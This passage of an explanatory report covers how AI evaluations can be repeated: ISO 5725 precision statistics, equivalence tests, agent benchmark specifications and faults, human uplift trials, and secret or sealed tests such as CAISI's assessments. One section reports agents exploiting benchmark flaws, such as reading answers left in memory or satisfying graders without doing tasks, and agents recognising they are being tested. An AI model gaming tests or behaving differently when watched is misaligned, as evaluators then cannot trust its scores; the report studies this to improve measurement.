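| B | 78.6 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 80.5 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 0.8 |
| D | 80.6 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 0.6 |
| E | 83.3 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 1.0 |

The statistician calculates the variances in three steps:

1. The squares of the five differences add up to 4.12. Dividing by twice the number of laboratories gives s_r² = 0.41, so s_r is 0.64.
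2. The five averages have a variance of 4.2. Part of this is chance, because each average comes from only two tests. That part is s_r²/2, or 0.2.
3. Subtracting it leaves s_L² = 4.0, so s_L is 2.0. If the result is negative, the statistician sets it to zero.

The study is meant to show what ordinary staff can achieve with the written method. ISO therefore wants each laboratory to use people who normally do such work and generally to give them no explanation beyond the text. Staff should report mistakes rather than quietly adjust the results. A panel then considers whether odd results came from a defect in the instructions.

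ISO also specifies how to deal with outliers. Cochran's test detects a laboratory whose own results vary unusually widely, and Grubbs' test detects one whose average is far from the rest. The statistician first looks for a technical explanation, such as a copying error or the wrong sample, and normally discards an extreme result that remains unexplained. Any rule for discarding outliers makes the method look somewhat more precise than it is. With only three laboratories, Grubbs' test can't detect an outlier, because its critical value is the largest value the statistic can reach.

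The number of laboratories matters much more than the number of tests in each. ISO's planning formula gives the range around the true s_R in which the estimate should fall with 95% probability. For laboratories that differ as much as those in the example and test twice each, the results are:

| Laboratories | Likely error in s_R |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±94% |
| 5 | ±66% |
| 10 | ±44% |
| 20 | ±30% |
| 40 | ±21% |

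If the true limit between laboratories is 5.9 points, a study with ten laboratories could easily report anything from 3.3 to 8.5. Having each laboratory test four times instead of twice would reduce the likely error only from 44% to 43%. The three GSM8K scores from the Network's 2024 pilot had a standard deviation of 3.4 points before the institutes compared their code and 0.9 points after. Neither figure is a sound basis for a limit.

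Better statistics can't make up for having too few laboratories. In *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026) simulated studies with 3 to 50 laboratories and compared ways of estimating the variances by resampling (drawing repeatedly from the observed results). For confidence intervals, they recommend drawing laboratories at random and then drawing results within each. Their methods did worse when there were very few laboratories or when the differences between laboratories dominated, and an AI study could well have both problems. In the five-laboratory example, their formula gives a standard error of about 2.4 for s_L², which is estimated at 4.0.

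### Where ISO's assumptions fit AI tests badly

In one respect AI is an easy subject for such a study, because every laboratory can have an exact copy of an open model. Laboratories can't have identical samples of coal, whose sulphur content is the subject of one of the worked examples in Part 2. A model that runs on its developer's servers is more difficult, because it may change between one laboratory's test and the next.

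ISO's method is for results on a continuous scale that are roughly normally distributed. An average of 990 marks is close enough to normal if the score is around 80%, but not if it is 99.8%. The method doesn't work for single passes and failures, which matters for tests with only a few serious tasks. *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) proposes an alternative for such results, based on the beta-binomial distribution. In this model, each laboratory has its own probability of a pass, and the method estimates how much these probabilities differ.

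The spread also depends on the model, since one that gets 80% of questions right has more room to vary than one that gets 98%. ISO expects precision to change with the level of the quantity being measured, so it has laboratories test materials at several levels. The AI equivalent is to test several models of different ability and publish separate limits where necessary.

Part 2 assumes that all laboratories have about the same repeatability. But a laboratory that fixes the order of additions on its own machines and runs the model at temperature zero may get exactly the same score every time, while another that uses a busy provider does not. Averaging their variances would give a limit that is too wide for the first laboratory and too narrow for the second.

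The most serious problem is that AI laboratories aren't independent. ISO treats the participants as a sample of all the laboratories that might use the method. If eight of ten run the same harness, they will share its faults, and s_L will be too small. The scope of the 2025 edition, as ANSI reproduces it, also assumes a standardised method that several laboratories use regularly, whereas AI benchmarks and harnesses often change within months. ISO allows preliminary estimates for newer methods, and most limits for AI tests would have to be preliminary.

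### Why "no significant difference" doesn't prove agreement

Suppose two laboratories each run 20 expensive tasks once and get 80% and 70%. With w = 0.04, the difference has a standard error of 6.3 points, so a gap has to exceed 12.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The laboratories could report "no significant difference", but their data are also compatible with a true gap of 20 points. Running fewer tasks would raise the threshold and make it easier to find no significant difference.

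An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two results are the same. The laboratories first agree on the largest gap that would not matter for their purpose, such as three points, and then have to show that the true gap is smaller. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap of +3 or more and the other against a gap of −3 or less. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3.

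| Test at each laboratory | Measured gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Agreement within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 1 run | 10 points | −0.4 to 20.4 | No | Not shown |
| 198 questions, 5 runs | 1 point | −0.5 to 2.5 | No | Shown |
| 198 questions, 5 runs | 2.5 points | 1.0 to 4.0 | Yes | Not shown |
| 198 questions, 20 runs | 1 point | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Shown |

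In the last row, the laboratories have shown both that their results differ and that the difference is too small to matter. This is common in large tests and isn't a contradiction.

If two laboratories each run a 198-question test five times, the measured gap between their scores has to be below about 1.5 points to show that they agree within three points. Laboratories with no real difference would meet this requirement about 91% of the time. With only one run each, they could never meet it, even with identical scores, because the interval would extend more than three points either side of the measured gap. They also have to fix the margin before seeing the results, because a laboratory that has already seen a four-point gap will be tempted to decide that five points don't matter.

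### HiBayES for small samples

A single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so testers can't always collect enough data for a clear answer. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Like NIST's GLMMs, the method models the chance of success and accounts for how the data are grouped, with repeated attempts grouped by question and questions grouped by subject area. It adds a prior, a description of how plausible different values are before the test. The result is a distribution of plausible values, which a tester can use to find the probability that a score is above some threshold.

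The advantage with small samples comes mostly from partial pooling, in which the estimate for one group also uses data from the others. Suppose an agent solves three of four cryptography puzzles and about 30% of the puzzles in other areas. Analyzed separately, its success rate in cryptography would be 75%. If the other areas together carry as much weight as six puzzles, a simplified version of partial pooling gives (3 + 0.3 × 6) / (4 + 6), or 48%. This is usually a better estimate, but if the agent really is unusually good at cryptography, it will understate a dangerous ability until there are more data.

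Luettgau and colleagues point out that a t-test with a non-significant result is inconclusive, while their method can also support a finding of equivalence. In their comparison table, two quantities differ if their credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability) don't overlap, and are equivalent if the intervals overlap fully. This equivalence rule is too lenient for comparing laboratories, because two tiny tests can both produce intervals from 40% to 90%, which overlap fully although the true values may be far apart. It would be safer to calculate the probability that the difference is within the agreed three points and require it to be at least 95%.

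The choice of prior also matters most when data are scarce. If three laboratories take part, an analyst who assumes that laboratories rarely differ by more than one point will estimate a much smaller s_L than an analyst who allows for differences of ten points. A standard that permits Bayesian analysis should therefore specify the prior, and testers should show how the result changes under another reasonable prior. With 198 questions and five runs, the methods should give similar answers, and the simple formulas are easier to check.

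### A tolerance clause

A standards body has to be careful about using the 5.9-point limit as a pass mark, because a vaguer protocol makes laboratories differ more, which raises s_R and the limit. A poor standard would then be easier to comply with than a good one. The clause below avoids this by using the limit only to decide when laboratories must investigate, and by setting a separate margin for claims of agreement, based on users' needs. Its figures come from the worked example, but a real standard would take them from an interlaboratory study.

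1. Scope: This clause applies to the average score on the 198 questions in version 1.0 of the benchmark, for scores between 70% and 90%. The laboratories must test identical copies of the model file and follow the same protocol.

2. Reporting: Each laboratory runs every question five times and submits the mark for every answer before it sees another laboratory's results. It reports one 95% margin for this benchmark and another for similar questions.

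3. Repeated tests in one laboratory: Two results should differ by no more than 1.8 points. If they differ by more, the laboratory looks for the cause and reports both results.

4. Results from two laboratories: If the gap is more than 1.8 points, both laboratories compare their settings. If it is more than 5.9 points, they also compare their logs question by question, and neither result may support a claim of conformity until they have explained the gap. They publish the original scores alongside any corrected ones.

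5. Claims of agreement: Laboratories may state that their results agree only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within ±3 points. The absence of a significant difference is not sufficient.

6. Source and expiry of the limits: The limits come from a study with at least ten laboratories, using at least two different harnesses, and three models. The publisher states the uncertainty of s_R and repeats the study after any change to the protocol that could affect scores, and at least every two years.

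## How do the rules change for AI agents and for studies with human participants?

A specification for question-and-answer tests fixes what the model receives and how the tester marks its reply. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so a specification for agent tests also has to cover the tools, websites and files around the model, and when a run ends. The Network's best practice document refers testers of agents to works such as AI 800-2 and the *Example Protocol* of METR, a US non-profit that measures what agents can do. The protocol covers a whole evaluation, from eliciting an agent's abilities to scoring its runs. In a study with human participants, the result also depends on the people, and another laboratory will have to recruit different participants.

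### What to freeze and what to log

Suppose an agent has to refund a cancelled flight. In one run, it looks up the booking and finds that the ticket is refundable. In another, it starts with the airline's rules, gets an error from a slow website and guesses. Both runs use the same prompt, model and settings, but the different first step changes every later one.

Small differences between laboratories also add up over a long task. If a task takes 20 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of succeeding, the agent completes the task 82% of the time. If less reliable tools at another laboratory reduce that chance to 98%, the agent completes the task only 67% of the time.

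*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends freezing the test environment when a benchmark is released and not relying on websites that keep changing. It also recommends stating tool versions in the prompt, clearing all leftovers from one task before starting the next, and stopping the test if an outside service fails.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls for benchmarks that change, with renamed fields, reordered data and simulated faults. Agents will meet all of these in real use, and a fixed set of tasks makes it easier to look up answers. A benchmark can change and still be reproducible if its makers freeze the program that generates the variations and testers publish the random seed they used. Another laboratory can then recreate the same faults, or use a new seed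 to get fresh tasks.

Testers should report an agent's success at several token budgets, because the effect of a larger budget depends on the agent and the task. The UK AI Security Institute has found that agents in hacking tests can keep solving more tasks when testers allow much larger budgets than usual, but in the Network's joint exercise, doubling the budget barely helped. Testers can get the results for all of these budgets from one long run if the log records how many tokens the agent had used when it finished and nobody told the agent its limit.

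An agent specification needs these details in addition to the general protocol fields:

| Part of the test | What to freeze | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Files, accounts and simulated date, restored before every run | The state before and after each run |
| Tools and websites | Tool versions and saved copies of web pages | Every call, reply and error |
| Scaffold | Code, instructions and rules for retrying | Every message to and from the model |
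| Limits | Tokens, steps, time and money | What each run used and which limit ended it |
| Simulated user | The model that plays the user, with its instructions | The full conversation |
| Grader | Version, instructions and a reference solution | The mark and the evidence for it |

### Errors in agent benchmarks

A test can give a wrong score even if nothing in it changes between runs. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a sound result. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent has completed the task.

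Several widely used benchmarks failed at least one of these conditions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and an empty reply counts as a correct refusal | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent can pass without doing the work | A score of 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The test inputs miss many errors | Scores 31 percentage points too high |
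| SWE-bench Verified | The tests miss unusual cases | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are wrong |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The grader matches text badly | Scores 5.2% too high |

On the airline tasks, the agent that did nothing beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Errors can also make scores too low, as in a case Zhu and colleagues cite where unstated assumptions about the format of answers lowered them by 5.3%.

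They turned these lessons into a checklist with sections on tasks, graders and reporting, and applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The ten were popular benchmarks, not a random sample, so the figures don't show how common such faults are in general, but they do show faults in the benchmarks that developers quote. When the makers of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, applied the checklist during development, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

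Two of the most useful checks are easy to run: a reference solution should pass every task, and an agent that does nothing should fail every task that requires an action. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If good agents keep failing a task that should be easy, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

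### Agents that exploit or recognise a test

A capable agent may find a shortcut that the benchmark's makers missed. KernelBench, for example, left the correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's code could read them. NIST's AI centre has described agents that looked up published solutions online or satisfied a grader without doing the task.

Testers need to decide beforehand what counts as cheating and how to score it. Looking up a solution may be legitimate if the task allows research, but not if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can work out the answer. If an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and ten of those passes exploited a flaw, its score is 60% if those ten count as passes, 50% if they count as failures and about 56% if the tester excludes them. The best remedy is to fix the flaw, run the affected tasks again and publish both scores. Otherwise, another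 laboratory may seem to have failed to reproduce the result only because its agent did not find the flaw.

A model that recognises a test might behave differently in real use, so signs of recognition weaken conclusions about real use. Suppose an agent steals no data in 1,000 simulated office tasks but remarks in 300 of them that the office seems fake. Those 300 runs show how it behaves when it suspects a test. The other 700 are better evidence, but the agent may have recognised some of those as tests too. Dropping the 300 runs wouldn't solve the problem, since the remaining tasks may also be easier or less tempting. A tester can make the 300 tasks more realistic and rerun them, but even if the agent again steals no data, the result would support only a cautious claim about its behaviour in a real office.

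### Consistency as well as average success

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share pₜ of its runs of task t, its outcome consistency over T tasks is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Imagine two agents that each attempt 100 tasks five times and succeed in 80% of their attempts. One solves 80 tasks every time and never solves the other 20, so C is 1. The other solves each task in four of five attempts, so C is 0.36. The owner of the first agent can give a person the 20 tasks it always fails, while the owner of the second can't tell which attempts will fail.

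The number of runs per task affects C. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 with five runs per task but 0.05 with 20, so two laboratories have to use the same number to compare their scores. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect 1, so C means little without the average success rate. The formula also needs a version number, because readers found a mistake in the one in an earlier preprint.

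Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in four groups. Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using τ-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

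| Group | What the metrics measure | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost | Outcomes vary a lot, and agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, format changes or rewording | Most agents cope with faults and new formats, but many are sensitive to rewording |
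| Predictability (three) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a combined score | The match has improved, but on GAIA the separation has not |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation |

Over these roughly two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

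Part of the slow progress may come from the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so robustness had little room to rise. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. Errors made 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench unusable. With those tasks removed, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence matched their results better, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

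The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. But the safety score can also hide one, because it is 1 minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks at the highest severity (1.0) scores 0.99, the same as an agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks at the lowest severity (0.25). Testers should therefore publish the number of violations at each level of severity.

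In Princeton University's comment on AI 800-2, the same group used an earlier round of this work, with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The group asked NIST to make reliability a fifth principle of protocol design and to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. It also asked that reports distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that work alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unsuitable for issuing refunds unsupervised.

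A good report might read: "The agent succeeded in 80% of 500 runs. It solved 62 of the 100 tasks in all five runs and nine in none. It committed two serious violations." The results for each task should also be available. As *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out, the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. An agent may come first only because the sample contains many tasks that happen to suit it.

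Agent tests also give researchers many chances to pick a result they like. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that prompts, models, temperatures and ways of reading the answers combine into a huge number of set-ups, and that trying another one costs almost nothing. For example, ten prompts, four models, three temperatures and three ways of reading answers make 360 set-ups. If no real effect exists, about 18 will give a significant result at the 5% level. Preregistration shows readers which set-up the researchers chose before seeing any results.

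### Studies of human uplift

Uplift is the amount by which AI improves what people can do. If 20% of people complete a task with AI and 10% complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Automated benchmarks don't measure this, because a model that can produce the right answer may not help users who ask the wrong question or misunderstand the reply. NIST published its draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026.

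Researchers outside NIST have proposed detailed rules for studies with human participants, which are usually randomised trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from four kinds of validity used in the social sciences: whether the statistics support a difference, whether AI caused it, whether the tasks measure the intended ability, and whether the result holds for other people and settings. It adds a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability.

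The measured uplift depends on the comparison group as well as the AI. Suppose 20% of participants succeed at a task with AI, 12% with internet search and 5% with no help. The uplift is 15 percentage points compared with no help, but 8 compared with internet search. The Network's document suggests using the status quo, such as internet search, as the baseline. That needs a more exact definition now that search engines show answers written by AI. A specification should state whether the comparison group may see those answers and how the researchers check that nobody in the group uses a chatbot.

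Researchers should decide at random who gets the AI, because people who volunteer to use it may be more skilled to begin with. The specification also has to state how the researchers recruit participants, what the participants already know, how much training they get with the AI and how much time they have. A trial with biology students is poor evidence about either complete beginners or experienced virologists. The results should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who drop out. If struggling participants in the comparison group give up and the researchers count only those who finish, the group will look better than it was and the uplift will look too small.

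Preregistration fixes the main outcome, the exclusions and the analysis before recruitment starts. Publishing the plan can be risky if it describes how to test a dangerous skill. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government AI institutes host secure registers, with restricted access and an independent review of the methods before data collection begins.

The same paper argues that in safety studies, missing a real danger is a more serious error than raising a false alarm. It recommends recruiting enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, while many studies in other fields accept 80%. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, a trial needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance and about 325 for a 95% chance. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with a 95% chance would take about 1,130 people in each group.

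### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) shows how hard it is to get clear results. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the core series of tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

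This result doesn't show that AI made no difference. With groups of this size, the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% rate. Raising that chance to 95% would have taken about 525 people in each group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap, 69% against 55% in growing cells, fell just short of significance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

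### Repeating a study with other people and newer models

A laboratory can give a model the same question a hundred times, but a person who has done a task once is no longer a beginner at it. A second laboratory therefore needs new participants, who may be better or worse at the task than the first group. It should compare the uplift, meaning how much AI improves the success rate, rather than the raw success rates. If the success rate is 20% with AI and 10% without it in the first study, and 40% and 30% in the second, the uplift is 10 percentage points in both. But AI doubled the success rate in the first study and raised it by only a third in the second, so the laboratories have to agree in advance which measure to compare.

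Chance also matters far more in studies with human participants than in most automated tests. Suppose two studies use identical methods, with 200 people in each group and true success rates of 20% in one group and 10% in the other. The uplifts they report could differ by almost 10 points, which is about as large as the true uplift. Each study has about an 80% chance of a significant result, so both will reach significance only about 64% of the time. It makes more sense to combine the two estimates than to call the replication a failure because one study missed the 5% threshold.

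The developer may replace the model before a second laboratory has recruited its participants. A trial with the new model doesn't measure the same thing, and a higher uplift could come from the model, from different participants or from people's growing experience with AI. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who work on such studies, describes standardised task libraries and versioned test infrastructure as emerging solutions. These keep the tasks and software the same but don't restore access to a retired model.

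If the old model is still available, a laboratory can randomly assign participants to the old model, the new model or no AI. The old-model group shows whether the earlier result holds for new people, and comparing it with the new-model group shows what the new model added. With 200 people in each group, including the old model raises the number of participants from 400 to 600. If the old model is gone, the laboratory can still keep the tasks, recruitment rules and comparison group the same, but it can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new participants.

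## Can a test be repeated when its questions or the model are secret?

A laboratory can repeat a secret test only if it gets access to the questions and the model, so most outsiders have to rely on indirect checks, each of which covers less than a full repetition. Outsiders may be able to confirm that the questions have not changed, that an agreed program did the scoring, or that another tester with different questions reached a similar conclusion.

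Testers keep questions secret because models may otherwise train on them, and because some questions about weapons or hacking are dangerous to publish. A closed model runs only on servers its developer controls, so outsiders can question it but not copy it, and the developer can change or withdraw it. Testers and developers may also withhold the results, so even when a test is public, anyone who repeats it has nothing to compare their results with.

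### NIST's sealed tests

The simplest solution is for a trusted body to keep the questions and run every test itself. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the grading service it announced in July 2026, works this way. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and publishes the scores. NIST (2026) hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually but started with three, and has published *AITE Test Results* for one example model:

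| Field | Task | Hidden cases | Example model's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Say whether an image shows no, one or two quantum dots (tiny structures that trap electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error of 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Genomics | Judge whether all the listed variants in a piece of genome are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate of 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost of 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

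Entrants can read a specification of each test. For the quantum test, NIST (2026) gives the answer format and the scoring formula, and explains that an algorithm labelled the images and four experts checked the labels. Entrants don't see the images, and the specification mentions a "fixed prompt" without printing it.

The formula alone shows that the example model did worse than it would have by always giving the same answer. The model has to give a probability for each of the three states, and always answering "one third each" would produce an error of at most 2/9, or 0.22. In the genome test, it did worse than a coin flip, which would have an average error rate of 0.5. The model may be bad at these tasks, or the prompt may have been confusing, but an outsider can't tell which without the prompts and answers. Another laboratory can't test the same model either, because NIST lists it as open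 source but doesn't name it.

### Releasing part of a benchmark

A tester can publish some of the questions and keep the rest secret. For example, if a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its makers publish 200 of them, chosen at random, outsiders can check those 200 for ambiguous wording and wrong answers, and run that part of the test themselves.

The split also helps detect training on the published questions. If a model gets 85% of those right but only 70% of the sealed ones, the 15-point gap is five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Equal scores are less informative, because both parts may have leaked.

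If a test covers hazardous material, its makers can publish only the harmless questions. The published questions are then no longer a random sample of the test, so a gap between a model's scores on the published and secret questions may come from their different subjects rather than from training on the published ones.

### Committing to a dataset with a hash

A tester can prove that a secret dataset has not changed by publishing its cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint:

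1. The tester puts the questions, answers and scoring program into one file and adds a long random number.
2. A hash function turns the file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different string. The function is designed so that nobody can find a second file with the same string, or work out the file from the string.
3. The tester publishes the string before testing any model.
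4. When the benchmark retires, the tester publishes the file, or shows it to an auditor if the questions are hazardous. Anyone with the file can calculate the string again and compare.

The random number prevents anyone from guessing the answer key from its hash. Ten questions with four options each have only about a million possible answer keys, so without the random number a computer could quickly hash them all and find the match.

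A matching string proves that the tester didn't change the file after publishing the hash. It doesn't prove that the questions were good, that they stayed secret or that the tester ever ran the model on them. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of 20 datasets and later reveal only the one with the most convenient results. To prevent this, testers should say beforehand which dataset they will use for which test.

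Publishing a separate hash for each question, computed with its own random number, lets an auditor inspect a sample of the questions while the rest stay secret. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

### Tests in which neither side sees the other's files

A tester may not want to show a developer the questions, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software called PySyft. According to ExecutiveGov, the software lets researchers analyse non-public data without seeing or copying it.

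One technique is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe joint work on it by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute. In general, a test in an enclave has four steps:

1. The tester and the developer both read and approve the program that will run the test.
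2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip issues a signed statement containing the program's hash. Both sides check that it matches the program they approved.
3. The developer sends the model and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only what both sides have agreed on, such as the average score.

This proves that the approved program calculated the score from the files it received, as long as the chip is secure. If the program also releases the hashes of those files, a second tester can later confirm that they are using the same model and questions. But the developer might have supplied a different model from the one it sells. The tester can look for a switch by asking both models some public questions and comparing the answers.

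Privacy also makes errors harder to find. If the program releases only an average, nobody can read the transcripts to find a broken question or a model that cheated. The two sides could let the program release a few random transcripts, but each one would reveal a question.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a first use of double-blind evaluation on a leading closed model. CAISI's agreement is for research, though. NIST expects the findings to inform future voluntary standards and recommendations but has not yet made the method a standard procedure.

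### Models that change or disappear

A closed model can suddenly become unavailable. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government decided in June 2026 that only citizens could use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended Fable 5. During the suspension, an outside laboratory couldn't have repeated a test of Fable 5, even with a complete specification and all the questions.

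Developers can reduce this problem by archiving each version they release. The archive needs to include the trained parameters, standing instructions, filters and software. The developer can publish a hash of the archive and let approved testers run the archived version after the public one is withdrawn. An independent body could also hold an encrypted copy in case the developer closes down or refuses access.

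The hash shows that the archive hasn't changed since the developer made it, but not that the archived model is the one that answered the original test. Stored answers from that test can help the tester check this. If the archived model responds very differently to the same prompts at the same settings, the tester has good reason to suspect that it is a different system.

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* mentions the advantage that providers can't change or withdraw such a model once somebody has it. This also means that a developer can't recall a dangerous model.

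### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

In 2026 CAISI tested two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June. Outsiders can download both models, but they can repeat only some of the tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes these tests:

| Test | Are the questions public? | Can an outsider repeat it on GLM-5.2? |
|---|---|---|
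| Science, mathematics and SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Yes |
| ExploitBench and CTF-Archive (hacking) | Yes | Yes, but ExploitBench needs CAISI's version of the code for a close match |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | No |
| HijackEval (agent hijacking) | No, although some of the attacks are | No |
| Refusal of hacking and biology requests | No | No |

CAISI disclosed many details of its methods, including the graphics chips, the scaffold and the token budgets. It used the developer's recommended settings and ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version. In the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026 to check its set-up.

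That check is good evidence that CAISI was running the model properly, but it provides little evidence about whether PortBench is a fair test. CAISI promised in May to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but the July assessment still had only a short one. It gives the score as the "maximum percentage" of hidden test cases passed, without specifying whether that means the best of several attempts.

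PortBench produced some of the largest gaps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led China's GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public SWE-bench Verified (81% to 75%) but by 36 points on PortBench (78% to 42%). Training on public questions could explain the difference, but PortBench may also be harder or require a different skill. The American lead doesn't depend only on secret tests, since GPT-5.5 also led by 31 points on the public CTF-Archive.

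Outsiders also have trouble repeating the American half of the comparison. For the tests of ability, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview that the public can't get, with some safeguards switched off. It ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but reached the American ones through cloud services, so the PortBench tasks passed through other companies' systems only when it tested the American models. A contract can forbid those companies from keeping the tasks, but outsiders can't easily check that they comply.

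How DeepSeek V4 compared with American models depended on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, using its own suite, put it about eight months behind. CAISI says that it committed to the suite in advance and didn't pick benchmarks by their results. This was the right procedure, but the evaluation includes no hash or dated list that would let an outsider confirm that CAISI followed it.

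CAISI gave five subject areas equal weight in its overall comparison. For one of them, abstract reasoning, the only benchmark it listed was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, so about a fifth of the weight may depend on questions that the public can't see. An outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, keeps these questions, but CAISI averaged the tasks differently, so the two organisations' scores aren't directly comparable.

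The best independent check comes from the UK institute, AISI, which tested both models on its own hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had also matched it with in cybersecurity. In long simulated attacks on computer networks, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The two institutes used largely different questions and reached similar conclusions, which supports CAISI's judgement of GLM-5.2's hacking ability. The agreement doesn't confirm any single score, and AISI's tests didn't cover the software engineering that PortBench measures.

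Private companies rated GLM-5.2 more highly than CAISI did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI's tests involved building exploits and solving hacking puzzles, and this difference in tasks may explain the different results. The companies and CAISI could check this by running each other's tests on the same downloaded model.

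### DualChem

Hazardous questions are harder to share than ordinary ones, even after a benchmark is retired. DualChem, which Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, measures how models handle chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate research or to cause harm. Scale AI developed it under a research agreement with NIST's centre, now called CAISSI, which helped decide its scope and question categories.

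Scale published a paper, the results for about 30 models and a general description of the 600 questions. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry improved from about 32% to 48% with a model's help. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous but usually answered it anyway.

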